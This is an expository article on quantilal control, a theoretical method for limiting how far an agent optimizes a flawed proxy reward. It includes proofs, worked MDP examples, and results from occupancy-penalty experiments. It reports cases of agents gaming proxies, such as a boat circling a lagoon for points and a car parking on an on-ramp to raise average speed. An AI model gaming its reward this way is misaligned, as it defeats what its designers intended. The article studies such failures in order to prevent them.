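# Quantilal control: Vanessa Kosoy's extension of quantilization to sequential decisions

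## Quantilizers and the problem of repeated decisions

Quantilal control is a method for choosing how an AI agent should act over a sequence of decisions when its stated goal may contain errors. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), introduced it in two forum posts on 12 April 2018. The method extends the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015 for an agent that makes a single choice. Both methods start from behaviour that people already trust and let the agent improve on it by a limited amount.

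The limit is needed because designers can seldom write down everything they want, so they give the agent a proxy, a measurable score that usually goes along with what they want. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent trained on a boat racing game. The agent found a small lagoon where it could go in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly, so it scored highly while losing every race. The score is a fair guide to how well a boat is doing among ordinary ways of racing, but not when the agent does something as unusual as circling in the lagoon.

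Maximization makes this kind of failure likely, because an agent searching for the highest score tends to find places where the score is too high. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes overoptimization as using a metric to the point where further optimization does nothing or does harm. Kosoy's posts concern the variant called extremal Goodhart, in which hard optimization takes the agent outside the region where the proxy was reliable.

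### What a quantilizer does

Taylor introduced quantilizers in a paper she wrote as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. A quantilizer needs a utility function to score outcomes, a base distribution that gives each available action a probability, and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones, until their total probability under the base distribution reaches q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 0.1, it draws from the top tenth of the base distribution. With q = 1, it copies the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer that considers only actions the base distribution might produce.

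The base distribution could, for instance, weight actions by how likely a person is to take them. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, warns of a maximizer that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. If a human trader would do something that crashes the market once in 10,000 decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer built on that trader would do it at most once in 1,000.

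That figure follows from how the agent samples. Write b(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer throws away the lower-ranked actions and scales up the rest by 1/q so that the probabilities again sum to one. (An action that straddles the cut-off gets only the part that fits.) So Q(a) ≤ b(a)/q for every action. Now let c(a) be a cost that the utility function leaves out, unknown to the agent but never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

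Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ b(a)c(a).

The expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution, or ten times for q = 0.1. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the cost is, but it offers little protection if the expected cost under the base distribution is already large.

Taylor also proved that no strategy does better under the same limit. Suppose a strategy takes some action a* with probability greater than b(a*)/q, and the hidden cost is 1/b(a*) for that action and zero for every other. The base distribution then has an expected cost of exactly 1, while the strategy's is above 1/q. Any strategy that respects the limit for every possible cost must therefore keep the probability of each action a at or below b(a)/q. Under that cap, a strategy gets the most expected utility by giving the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the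 next best, and so on until the probability runs out, as a quantilizer does.

Ryan Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that maximizing a weighted sum of the proxy and a bonus for resembling human behaviour lacks the same protection. An agent that does this still settles on one action, and if the actions form a continuum, any single action has probability zero under the base distribution. All the hidden cost could come from that action without raising the expected cost under the base distribution.

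### Why the costs must not be negative

The derivation multiplies an inequality by c(a). This step fails if c(a) can be negative, which happens when some actions bring benefits that the utility function does not record. Large hidden harms and benefits can then cancel out on average under the base distribution, but a quantilizer may keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones.

Carey works this out for an agent whose true performance is the proxy reward plus an unknown implicit reward. The people who demonstrate the task may leave things out of the proxy, but the implicit reward averages at least −k under their own behaviour. If the implicit reward can never exceed c, a q-quantilizer's expected performance is at least its expected proxy reward minus k/q minus c(1−q)/q. For q = 0.1, the deduction is 10k + 9c. For example, suppose the demonstrators have a 99% chance of a hidden benefit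 of 1 and a 1% chance of a hidden loss of 99, so that c = 1 and k = 0. A 0.1-quantilizer can have a 10% chance of the loss, which makes its average implicit reward −9.

With c = 0 this is Taylor's original case, and for any such ceiling quantilization gives the best guarantee there is. Carey shows that other assumptions favour other strategies:

- If hidden losses have a floor but hidden benefits have no ceiling, the best guarantee comes either from maximizing the proxy or from imitating the demonstrators.
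- If there is no limit in either direction, only exact imitation guarantees anything. Every other strategy, quantilizers included, can do arbitrarily badly.

Whether Taylor's assumption is reasonable therefore depends on the task. It requires people to capture everything that matters in either the utility function or the behaviour they demonstrate, and it requires the agent not to make large, unrecognized benefits rarer. A narrow task might meet these conditions, but they seem doubtful for an agent with open-ended autonomy, because ordinary actions can have large downstream effects, both good and bad. The weaknesses Taylor identified, as listed by MIRI, include situations in which ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Even where the assumption holds, quantilizing is worthwhile only if a modest departure from the demonstrations gives a real gain in the proxy.

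### Many decisions in a row

Repeated games are the other weakness on that list. Suppose an agent quantilizes afresh at each of n steps. Each step can make the action taken up to 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, and these factors multiply, so a history of n actions can become up to (1/q)^n times as likely. For q = 0.1 and ten steps, the factor is ten billion. The step-by-step bound therefore does almost nothing to rule out a disaster that requires ten particular actions in a row, even if a human operator would never cause it by accident.

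Taylor illustrated the problem with two independent games. In each, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility. The base distribution is uniform, and q is one eighth. Quantilizing once over both choices means drawing from all pairs that sum to at least 1.5, which make up an eighth of the possibilities, so hidden cost rises by a factor of at most 8. Quantilizing each game separately means drawing both numbers from between 0.875 and 1. Those pairs make up only one sixty-fourth of the possibilities, and if all the hidden cost lies there, it rises by a factor of 64.

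Quantilizing once, over complete courses of action, preserves the 1/q bound but gains little over random play when there are many rounds. In 100 rounds of the same game, random play averages 0.5 a round and a 0.1-quantilizer that treats each round separately averages 0.95. A 0.1-quantilizer over complete sequences of 100 numbers averages only about 0.55, because the top tenth of random totals are only slightly above average. The advantage per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. The agent is guarding against every possible cost, including costs that depend on some exact combination of all 100 numbers.

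People usually have more specific beliefs about how harm arises. Taylor considered the assumption that costs are additive, meaning that each game has its own non-negative cost and the total is their sum. Quantilizing each game then multiplies each term by at most 1/q, so the total grows by at most a factor of 1/q, however many games there are. The agent gets 0.95 per round, and the original bound still holds.

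Taylor warned that the assumption can be badly wrong. In her example, a trading program decides every minute whether to buy or sell a single share, and the base distribution is a fair coin. Another computer records a 0 for every purchase and a 1 for every sale, and once it has a million digits it runs them as a program. If the trades spell out the code of a hostile AI, the result is catastrophic. Yet no single trade was more than twice as likely as under the coin, so anyone who assumed additive costs would conclude that this trader was at most twice as costly as coin flipping. Taylor noted that quantilizing each trade separately would not itself produce such a sequence. She wanted an intermediate condition, strict enough to exclude the encoded program and loose enough to allow something like a separate choice at each step. Kosoy's unknown penalty attaches to the situations an agent passes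 through and adds up over time. It is still an additive cost, but it no longer requires the games to be independent.

### Two attempts at sequential tasks

Everitt and colleagues had already tried to extend quantilization to agents that move through an environment. Their environment has a finite number of states, each with an observed reward and a true reward. The observed reward is corrupt in at most m of the states. In the simplest version, the agent can stay in any state, so it explores until it has visited them all, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and remains there.

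Suppose that, for any δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. If m of the N states are corrupt, a quantilizing agent with the best choice of δ loses at most 1 − (1 − √(m/N))² per step in the long run, compared with an agent that knows the true rewards. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this bound is about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the same conditions, agents that maximize observed reward can lose nearly 1 per step.

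In most environments an agent cannot collect reward by standing still, so it has to sample policies, which are rules for acting. Everitt and colleagues saw that sampling from the highest-scoring policies can fail completely. If one corrupt state gives a very high reward and has many routes in and out, the top policies may all be different ways of visiting that state, and choosing among them at random gives no protection. They proposed picking policies that draw their reward from separate sets of states, and giving a policy more weight the more states support it. The guarantee becomes weak when an agent spends most of its time travelling between rewards. They offered the procedure for theoretical purposes only, because it has to evaluate every policy that depends only on the current state.

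They tested the simpler agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and the empty tiles were worth 0.1. They compared the quantilising agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns which actions lead to the most reward, and with a softmax version that randomizes more. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

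| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

The Q-learning agent stayed on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agent often chose a goal tile, though its results varied widely between runs. All three values of δ admit the same tiles, the goals and the corrupt one, so choosing among them uniformly at random should earn about 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 with one, two and four goals. The results for two and four goals are close to these figures. The results for one goal are lower, and much lower at δ = 0.8. Everitt and colleagues do not explain why the one-goal results fall short.

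Carey tried harder tasks, using human demonstrations as the base distribution. He treated each episode as a single choice, ranked the recorded episodes by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to imitate them. In Mountain Car, the proxy was how far right the car stood, while the true goal was to finish quickly. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the proxy was forward lean, while the true score rewarded staying upright and moving forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game score, while the true score deducted points for trapping the ball between two bumpers. The demonstrations consisted of 901 episodes for Mountain Car, about 3,800 for Hopper, and 380 for Video Pinball.

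Ordinary reinforcement learning gamed the proxy in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better on the true score. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations only in Hopper, at q = 0.01; in the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The Video Pinball result is awkward for the theory, because it is the only one of the three tasks where hidden rewards are never positive and Taylor's guarantee applies. However, the guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, and these networks only approximated one from a limited sample. At q = 0.01, about 38 episodes are left to learn from in Hopper and four in Video Pinball.

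### Markov decision processes

Treating an episode as a single choice leaves out how one step leads to the next. The standard model that includes this is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward for each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state and depend only on the current state and action. In the grid above, the states are the tiles and the actions are the four moves and staying put. In Taylor's independent games, by contrast, a choice in one game has no effect on the next.

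A policy assigns a probability to each action based on the current state and possibly the history so far. A base policy that people trust replaces the base distribution.

To compare policies over an unlimited future, Kosoy mostly uses geometric discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. The reward at step n, counting from 0, has weight (1−λ)λ^n, where the discount parameter λ is at least 0 and less than 1. The weights sum to one, so the value of a policy is a weighted average of its expected rewards. With λ = 0.9, the first three weights are 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081, and the first ten steps account for about 65% of the total weight, but with λ = 0.99 they account for less than 10%.

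## The quantilal policy as a game against an unknown penalty

Kosoy defines the quantilal policy through a two-player game. The agent first chooses a policy π, and an adversary then chooses a penalty P, which assigns every state a number that is zero or more. The adversary represents what the designers do not know about the errors in the proxy reward R. The discounted average of P under the base policy σ may be at most 1. The agent's payoff is the discounted average of R − ηP under its own policy, where the penalty weight η > 0 converts units of penalty into units of reward. The adversary tries to minimize this payoff, so the game is zero-sum.

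A quantilal policy is one that does best against the worst penalty, and the quantilum value is the payoff it secures:

QV = max over π of min over P of Eπ[R − ηP], where P ≥ 0 and Eσ[P] ≤ 1.

Here Eπ is the discounted average over the states that π visits. The budget reflects the assumption that the base policy incurs little of the hidden penalty on average, whatever form it takes.

### A price instead of a cap

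An ordinary quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Kosoy's game instead allows the agent to take on more hidden cost if the proxy reward rises by at least η for each extra unit.

The two ways of stating the problem are nearly equivalent. In Taylor's number-naming game, drawing from the top fraction q earns 1 − q/2 on average. The worst-case hidden penalty is 1/q, so weighting it by η gives a guaranteed payoff of 1 − q/2 − η/q. With η = 0.005, this is highest at q = 0.1, where it equals 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Both q = 0.2 and q = 0.05 give 0.875. Weighting the penalty by 0.005 therefore leads to the same strategy as capping it at 10.

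More generally, a policy that is best at some price is also best under a cap equal to its own worst-case cost. Conversely, for any cap there is a price at which the best policy under that cap is also optimal, though other policies may tie with it.

### Why the quantilum value is a guarantee

Let R* be the true reward of each state, which nobody knows, and let η be the amount by which the proxy overstates it on average under the base policy:

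η = Eσ[max(R − R*, 0)].

The penalty P = max(R − R*, 0)/η is never negative and averages exactly 1 under σ, so the adversary could have chosen it. Subtracting ηP from R removes any overestimate, leaving the smaller of R and R* in every state. For any policy π, the true value Eπ[R*] is therefore at least Eπ[R − ηP], which is at least the policy's worst-case payoff. A quantilal policy's worst-case payoff is QV, so its true value is at least QV.

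Using this result requires only an upper bound on the average overestimate. Suppose a racing score overstates true progress by an average of 0.001 per step when people race. The error might be spread over the whole course, or it might occur entirely in a lagoon where racers spend one step in a thousand and the score is too high by 1. The designers can set η = 0.001 without knowing which. If they set η too high, the agent gives up proxy reward it could safely have had, and if they set it too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

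This choice of η includes only overestimates, so underestimates cannot offset them, which matters for the hidden benefits that Carey studied. In the earlier example with a 1% chance of a hidden loss of 99, the net error is zero, but η is 0.01 × 99 = 0.99. The guarantee for a 0.1-quantilizer then allows a loss of up to 9.9, which covers the average loss of 9. A designer who estimated only the net error would set η to zero and expect no loss.

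QV is a lower bound on a quantilal policy's true value, but it does not guarantee an improvement on the base policy. Copying the base policy guarantees Eσ[R] − η, so QV is at least that much. If the proxy never understates the true reward in the states the base policy visits, Eσ[R] − η is exactly the base policy's true value, and a quantilal policy does at least as well. If the proxy understates the reward in some of those states, the base policy's true value is higher than Eσ[R] − η, and a quantilal policy can do worse than the base policy.

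### The worst penalty

The definition asks for a minimum over infinitely many penalties, but Kosoy's first proposition reduces it to a short formula. The formula uses the state occupancy Zπ(s), the discounted share of time that π spends in state s:

Zπ(s) = Σₙ (1−λ)λⁿ · Pr(the agent is in s at step n).

These shares add up to one, and an average over time becomes a sum over states: Eπ[R] = Σ Zπ(s)R(s). Let M be the occupancy ratio, the largest value of Zπ(s)/Zσ(s) among the states that π visits. The proposition is that the worst-case payoff of π equals

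Σ Zπ(s)R(s) − ηM.

The proof has two halves. First, no penalty can cost the agent more than M on average. Since Zπ(s) ≤ M·Zσ(s) in every state,

Σ Zπ(s)P(s) ≤ M · Σ Zσ(s)P(s) ≤ M.

Second, some allowed penalty has an average of exactly M under π. Let s* be the state with the largest ratio, and let P be 1/Zσ(s*) at s* and zero elsewhere. Its average under the base policy is 1, the maximum allowed, and its average under π is Zπ(s*)/Zσ(s*) = M. The adversary therefore does best by putting the whole penalty on the state that the agent over-occupies most.

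A penalty on a state that the base policy never visits uses none of the budget, so the adversary can make it arbitrarily large. If the agent visits such a state, its worst-case payoff has no lower limit. Copying the base policy always secures a finite payoff, so a quantilal policy never enters these states, whether they would be harmful or beneficial.

Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, uses the same argument to list the adversary's options. If the agent visits only states that the base policy visits, the adversary has one basic strategy for each such state s, which is to put the penalty 1/Zσ(s) on s alone. Every other penalty that uses the full budget is a mixture of these.

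The formula resembles ordinary quantilization, and it would be the same thing if the agent could choose any distribution over states. It would then fill the states with the highest reward, each up to M times its base occupancy, until the total reached one. That is the top fraction 1/M of the base occupancy. But an agent in an MDP chooses actions, and only some occupancies can result. Kosoy gives the exact condition. Write φ(s,a) for the discounted share of time in which the agent is in s and takes action a, ζ₀(s) for the probability of starting in s, and T(s|t,a) for the chance that action a leads from t to s. An occupancy is achievable if and only if it comes from non-negative numbers φ(s,a) that satisfy, for every state s,

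Σₐ φ(s,a) = (1−λ)ζ₀(s) + λ Σₜ,ₐ φ(t,a)T(s|t,a).

The left side is the time spent in s. The right side adds the contribution from starting there to the contribution from arriving there. Suppose an agent can enter a vault only from an empty corridor and has to leave after one step. Its occupancy of the vault is then at most λ times its occupancy of the corridor. A rule that kept only the highest-ranked states would keep the vault and drop the corridor, but no policy can occupy the vault without also occupying the corridor.

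A quantilal policy also depends on the agent's starting state, because that state affects the base occupancy and hence the worst penalty. In an ordinary MDP, by contrast, one policy can be optimal from every starting state.

### A two-state example

In this example, the MDP has two states, F and a neutral state. The agent starts in the neutral state, and at every step the next state is F with probability p. The proxy reward is 1 in F and 0 in the neutral state. The probability of being in F is p at every step from step 1 onwards, and those steps have a total weight of λ, so Z(F) = λp.

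The base policy uses p = 0.1. For any λ, a policy with p = 0.2 spends twice as much time in F and slightly less time in the neutral state. Its occupancy ratio is 2, so under any penalty on these states, it loses at most twice as much as the base policy.

For p of at least 0.1, the occupancy ratio is 10p and the guaranteed payoff is λp − 10pη = p(λ − 10η). With λ = 0.9, the quantilal policy has p = 1 if η is below 0.09 and p = 0.1 if η is above it. At η = 0.09, every p from 0.1 to 1 gives the same payoff. Capping the ratio at 2 would give p = 0.2, but no value of η makes that the unique optimum, so penalizing the ratio and capping it are only nearly equivalent.

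### Harm that depends on a sequence

Suppose that a single visit to F is harmless and that harm comes only from ten visits in a row. Under the base policy, the probability that any particular ten consecutive steps after the start are all visits to F is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. With p = 0.2, it is about one in ten million, which is 1,024 times as high. The bound of 2 does not cover this harm because a penalty assigns F a single number, which is the same on the first visit of a run as on the tenth.

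The objection applies to the whole guarantee, because the argument for QV assumes that each state has a true reward and that these rewards add up over time. If the true reward depends on the order of events, no R* on the given states describes it.

The usual reply is to put the relevant history into the state, which here means recording the length of the current run of visits, from 0 up to "ten or more". The model then has eleven states instead of two, and the harm is an ordinary penalty on the last of them. The occupancy of that state is (λp)¹⁰, so the policy with p = 0.2 has an occupancy ratio of 1,024. The guarantee holds again, but the deduction from that policy's payoff rises from 2η to 1,024η.

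The larger model also lets the agent find a better policy. Suppose it starts a run with probability 0.2 but, like the base policy, continues one with probability 0.1. With λ = 0.9, it spends about 16.5% of its time in F, compared with 18% for p = 0.2 and 9% for the base policy, so it keeps most of the extra reward. Its occupancy of every run length from one to "ten or more" is only about 1.8 times the base policy's, so harmful runs are less than twice as common.

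This works because the designers knew that long runs were dangerous. To cover harm from any pattern in the last twenty steps, the state would have to record all twenty, which allows more than a million combinations. Taylor's trading program would need a state for every possible record of its million trades. With that much memory, each history is practically its own state, and the agent is close to quantilizing over complete courses of action, where the gain per step shrinks towards zero. Additivity is therefore an assumption about the model as much as about the world. It holds if the state includes everything that harm depends on, which designers have to get right before they know what the harm is.

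### Occupancy penalties in experiments

Kosoy's two posts are purely theoretical. The nearest experiments penalize a different measure of how far an agent's occupancy departs from the base policy's. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r above zero over the states and actions that the base policy visits. They define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy. Their main theorem is that

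gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · (gain in proxy reward − √((1−r²)χ²)).

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in units of each reward's standard deviation under that policy. The term χ² is the chi-squared divergence, calculated by averaging the ratio of the agent's occupancy to the base policy's occupancy under the agent's policy, then subtracting one. Like Kosoy's formula, the theorem gives no protection if the agent goes where the base policy never goes.

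Kosoy's formula uses the largest ratio, while this one uses an average, and the two can differ greatly. In the two-state example with λ = 0.9, the policy with p = 0.2 has an occupancy ratio of 2 but a χ² of only about 0.1. The milder χ² penalty is enough because the assumption about errors is stronger. Kosoy's adversary can put an error of 1/Zσ(s) on a single rare state. Under the base policy, that error averages 1, but its square averages 1/Zσ(s), which is very large if the state is rare enough. A fixed correlation limits squared errors, so it rules out errors this concentrated.

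Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalizing differences in actions cannot give a similar guarantee. In their counterexample, the base policy has a small chance at each step of moving from one state to another that it can never leave. A second policy doubles this chance. The two policies choose almost the same actions, but over a long future the second spends about a third more time in the final state, where the proxy reward is high and the true reward is low.

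They tested the idea with an algorithm called Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO). It trains a second neural network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the base policy's, uses it to estimate the ratios, and subtracts a penalty from the proxy reward. The tasks included steering a few autonomous cars in traffic, setting lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, giving insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and watering tomatoes in a gridworld. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

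| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| χ² penalty on state occupancy | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| χ² penalty on state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

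Without a penalty, the agent hacked the proxy in every task. In traffic, where the proxy was average speed, a car stopped permanently on the on-ramp to keep the highway clear. Penalizing occupancy improved on the base policy in the pandemic and glucose tasks, while penalizing actions brought no real improvement. The version that looks only at states, which is the closest to Kosoy's, did best in the pandemic task but barely beat the base policy in traffic.

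In a fifth task, a language model was fine-tuned with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. Each prompt gets a single response, so penalties on actions and on occupancy are equivalent. Training with the χ² penalty raised the true reward from 16.37 to 16.94, while training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16.

These results support limiting occupancy in general, but they do not test Kosoy's rule. Laidlaw and colleagues mention quantilizers only as related work and never penalize the largest ratio. Their way of keeping training stable would also suit Kosoy's rule poorly, because the rule depends on the most extreme value. They limit how much the estimated ratio can change the reward, and they discard the most extreme 1% of values at each end when they estimate χ².

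Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, set up a game that looks more like Kosoy's. Their adversary may choose any reward function that has correlation r with the proxy and a fixed mean and variance under the base policy. If the proxy is rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, the agent's worst case is, up to scale and a constant,

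r·Eπ[R] − √(1−r²) · √(χ² − Eπ[R]²).

The penalty is again chi-squared. As in Kosoy's game, the adversary can make a state arbitrarily bad if the base policy never visits it. Yet Liu and colleagues found that agents trained with ORPO in the traffic task still spent about 0.04% of their time in unvisited states and actions. Training the ratio-estimating network more thoroughly halved this figure, and Liu and colleagues' own method reduced it to zero.

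Their method also improved the worst-case reward in traffic from about −19,600 to −268, on a scale where the base policy scores zero. That comparison leaves out the runs that entered unvisited territory, which makes ORPO look better than it was. But true reward fell from 16.9 to 12.7 in traffic. It also fell in the tomato and language-model tasks, though it rose in the pandemic and glucose tasks.

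## What quantilal policies look like and how to compute them

We can work out small cases by hand using the formula for the worst penalty. Suppose an agent begins in a start state with a proxy reward of 0 and makes one choice, which takes it permanently to state A, B or C. The proxy rewards of these states are 0, 0.6 and 1. The base policy chooses A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.4 and C with probability 0.1. Let λ = 0.9 and η = 0.1.

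Every policy spends 0.1 of its discounted time in the start state and divides the other 0.9 among A, B and C according to its choice probabilities. The base policy's occupancies are therefore 0.1 for the start state, 0.45 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.09 for C. The guaranteed payoff is the average proxy reward minus 0.1 times the occupancy ratio.

| Choice in the start state | Average proxy reward | Occupancy ratio | Guaranteed payoff |
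|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.306 | 1 | 0.206 |
| Always A | 0 | 2 | −0.2 |
| Always B | 0.54 | 2.5 | 0.29 |
| Always C | 0.9 | 10 | −0.1 |
| B with probability 0.8, C with 0.2 | 0.612 | 2 | 0.412 |

The mixture of B and C is the quantilal policy. To confirm this, suppose the adversary puts a penalty of about 1.42 on B, about 5.42 on C and nothing elsewhere. This uses the whole budget, since 0.36 × 1.42 + 0.09 × 5.42 ≈ 1. Subtracting η times the penalty leaves B and C each worth 0.458 per step, while A and the start state are worth 0. Against this penalty, no policy can earn more than 0.9 × 0.458 = 0.412, and the mixture guarantees that much.

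The same mixture is best for a wide range of penalty weights. Starting from the base policy, the agent can scale up B and C together by taking probability from A. Each unit added to the occupancy ratio then adds 0.9 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.306 of proxy reward. At a ratio of 2, A has no probability left. Beyond that, the agent can increase C only by taking probability from B, which adds just 0.9 × 0.1 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.036 per unit. Since the penalty is η per unit, the agent stops at a ratio of 2 for every η between 0.036 and 0.306. For smaller η it always chooses C, and for larger η it copies the base policy. In this example, designers could be wrong about η by a factor of two in either direction without changing what the agent does.

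An ordinary quantilizer with q = 0.5 makes the same choice. B and C together make up half of the base distribution, so B gets probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, C gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and A gets 0. The two methods agree because the agent chooses only once and can reach every outcome directly.

An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but here the best deterministic policy is to choose B every time, which guarantees only 0.29 because a policy that concentrates on one outcome is easier for the adversary to exploit.

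The starting distribution also affects the quantilal policy. Suppose the agent in this example has a one in ten chance of starting in C, with no choice to make. The base policy then spends about twice as much of its time in C, so time there is less exposed to penalties. As a result, the quantilal policy chooses C from the start state about 28% of the time instead of 20%.

### Policies without memory or a clock

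Kosoy defines a quantilal policy as the best of infinitely many policies, and she proves that a best one exists, so payoffs can't approach a limit that no policy attains. The set of policies is compact, so any sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to a policy in the set. Occupancies vary continuously with the policy, and the worst-case payoff can never drop suddenly at the limit, though it can rise suddenly, for instance when the chance of entering a state that the base policy never visits shrinks to zero. Therefore, for any sequence of ever better policies, some policy has a payoff at least as high as the limit of theirs.

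A policy could use its whole history, but Proposition 2 shows that some quantilal policy needs only the current state and the time step. Suppose a policy turns left in a corridor if it entered from the north and right if it entered from the south. If it is in the corridor at step 5, there is a 70% chance that it came from the north. A policy that instead turns left with probability 0.7 at step 5, whichever way it entered, gives the next state the same distribution. Kosoy proves by induction that averaging this way in every state at every step leaves the distribution of states unchanged at each step.

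Rewards and penalties attach to states, so the payoff is the same too. The replacement loses only the connection between the route and the turn, and penalties of this kind don't depend on that connection. If a harm depends on the route, the state would have to record the relevant part of it, as with the runs of visits in the earlier example.

Under geometric discounting, the policy can also ignore the time step (Proposition 3). In each state, the replacement policy takes each action with the probability the original policy gives it, averaged over time. In this average, step n counts in proportion to its discount weight times the probability of being in that state at step n.

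For example, when λ = 0.9, an agent might start in state X, stay there at step 0, and leave for good at step 1. It is in X at steps 0 and 1, so its occupancy of X is 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19. The action of leaving accounts for 0.09 of this, so the replacement policy leaves with probability 0.09/0.19, or about 47%, at every step it is in X. Some runs now stay in X for a long time and others leave at once, but the occupancy of X is still 0.1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.1/0.19) = 0.19.

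The general proof uses the balance equation for occupancies from the previous section. The original policy's occupancy satisfies that equation with the averaged action probabilities, and once those probabilities are fixed, the equation has only one solution. The proof depends on geometric discounting, where each step into the future multiplies the weight by the same λ. If only the first ten steps counted, an agent might need to know how many were left.

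*Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) proves a result that covers more than Kosoy's penalties. It concerns MDPs with known transitions in which an adversary picks the reward function from a given set. If that set is convex and compact, some stationary policy (one that depends only on the current state) attains the best guarantee. Kosoy's game meets these conditions when the base policy visits every state.

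### Computing the quantilum value

Programs for ordinary MDPs often work backwards, computing each state's value as its own reward plus the discounted value of the best next state. Gadot and colleagues show that adapting this method by subtracting the worst possible penalty in each state gives the wrong answer when one budget covers all the states, because the recursion lets the adversary use the full budget in every state at once.

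In the three-outcome example, the full budget allows a penalty of 10 on the start state, or 2.22 on A, or 2.78 on B, or 11.1 on C. Applying all four penalties at once makes "always B" look best, with a value of 0.19. That policy actually guarantees 0.29, while the quantilal policy guarantees 0.412.

Kosoy instead reverses the order of play. The payoff is linear both in the agent's occupancy and in the penalty, and each player chooses from a convex set, so a minimax theorem applies: the value of the game is the same if the adversary chooses first. Once the penalty is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary MDP with reward R − ηP. The adversary's problem is then a linear program, meaning that it minimizes a linear function under linear constraints. The unknowns are a value V(s) and a penalty P(s) for each state. The program minimizes

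Σ ζ₀(s)V(s)

subject to, for every state s and action a,

V(s) ≥ (1−λ)(R(s) − ηP(s)) + λ Σₜ T(t|s,a)V(t),

with P(s) ≥ 0 for every state and Σ Zσ(s)P(s) ≤ 1.

The main constraint requires V(s) to be at least what the agent can get by taking any action and then continuing from the next state. Minimizing lowers the starting value to the best the agent can achieve against the penalty, and also chooses the penalty that makes that value as low as possible. The minimum is QV. In the example, the solution has V(A) = 0, V(B) = V(C) = 0.458 and a value of 0.412 in the start state, with the penalties of 1.42 and 5.42 used above.

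### How the value changes with the parameters

Proposition 4 states that QV is a continuous, piecewise rational function of λ, η, the transition probabilities, the rewards, the starting distribution and the base occupancies. A rational function is one polynomial divided by another, and here the number of pieces is finite. As a function of η, the example has three pieces:

- 0.9 − 10η for η up to 0.036, where the agent always chooses C
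- 0.612 − 2η between 0.036 and 0.306
- 0.306 − η from 0.306 upwards, where the agent copies the base policy

Neighbouring pieces agree where they meet, at values of 0.54 and 0.

The proof uses the linear program, whose minimum lies at a corner of the region that the constraints allow. At a corner, as many constraints hold with equality as there are unknowns. The example has four states and so eight unknowns. Its eight equalities are the value equations of A, B and C, the two for choosing B or C from the start state, the zero penalties on A and the start state, and the full budget. Solving a set of linear equations gives a rational function of the coefficients. There are only finitely many ways to choose which constraints hold with equality, so QV always equals one of a finite list of rational functions.

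Corollary 1 applies this to agents that care more and more about the distant future. If the base policy is stationary, its occupancies are rational functions of λ, so QV is piecewise rational in λ alone. Two different rational functions can agree at only finitely many points, so QV stops switching pieces before λ = 1. QV also stays between the lowest reward minus η and the highest reward, so the last piece is bounded and QV converges as λ approaches 1. In the example, QV is 0.68λ − 0.2 for every λ above about 0.29, and it tends to 0.48.

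Without the condition on the base policy, QV could keep oscillating as λ approaches 1. For example, if the base policy alternates between two states, spending one step in the first, ten in the second, a hundred in the first, and so on, its occupancies do not converge.

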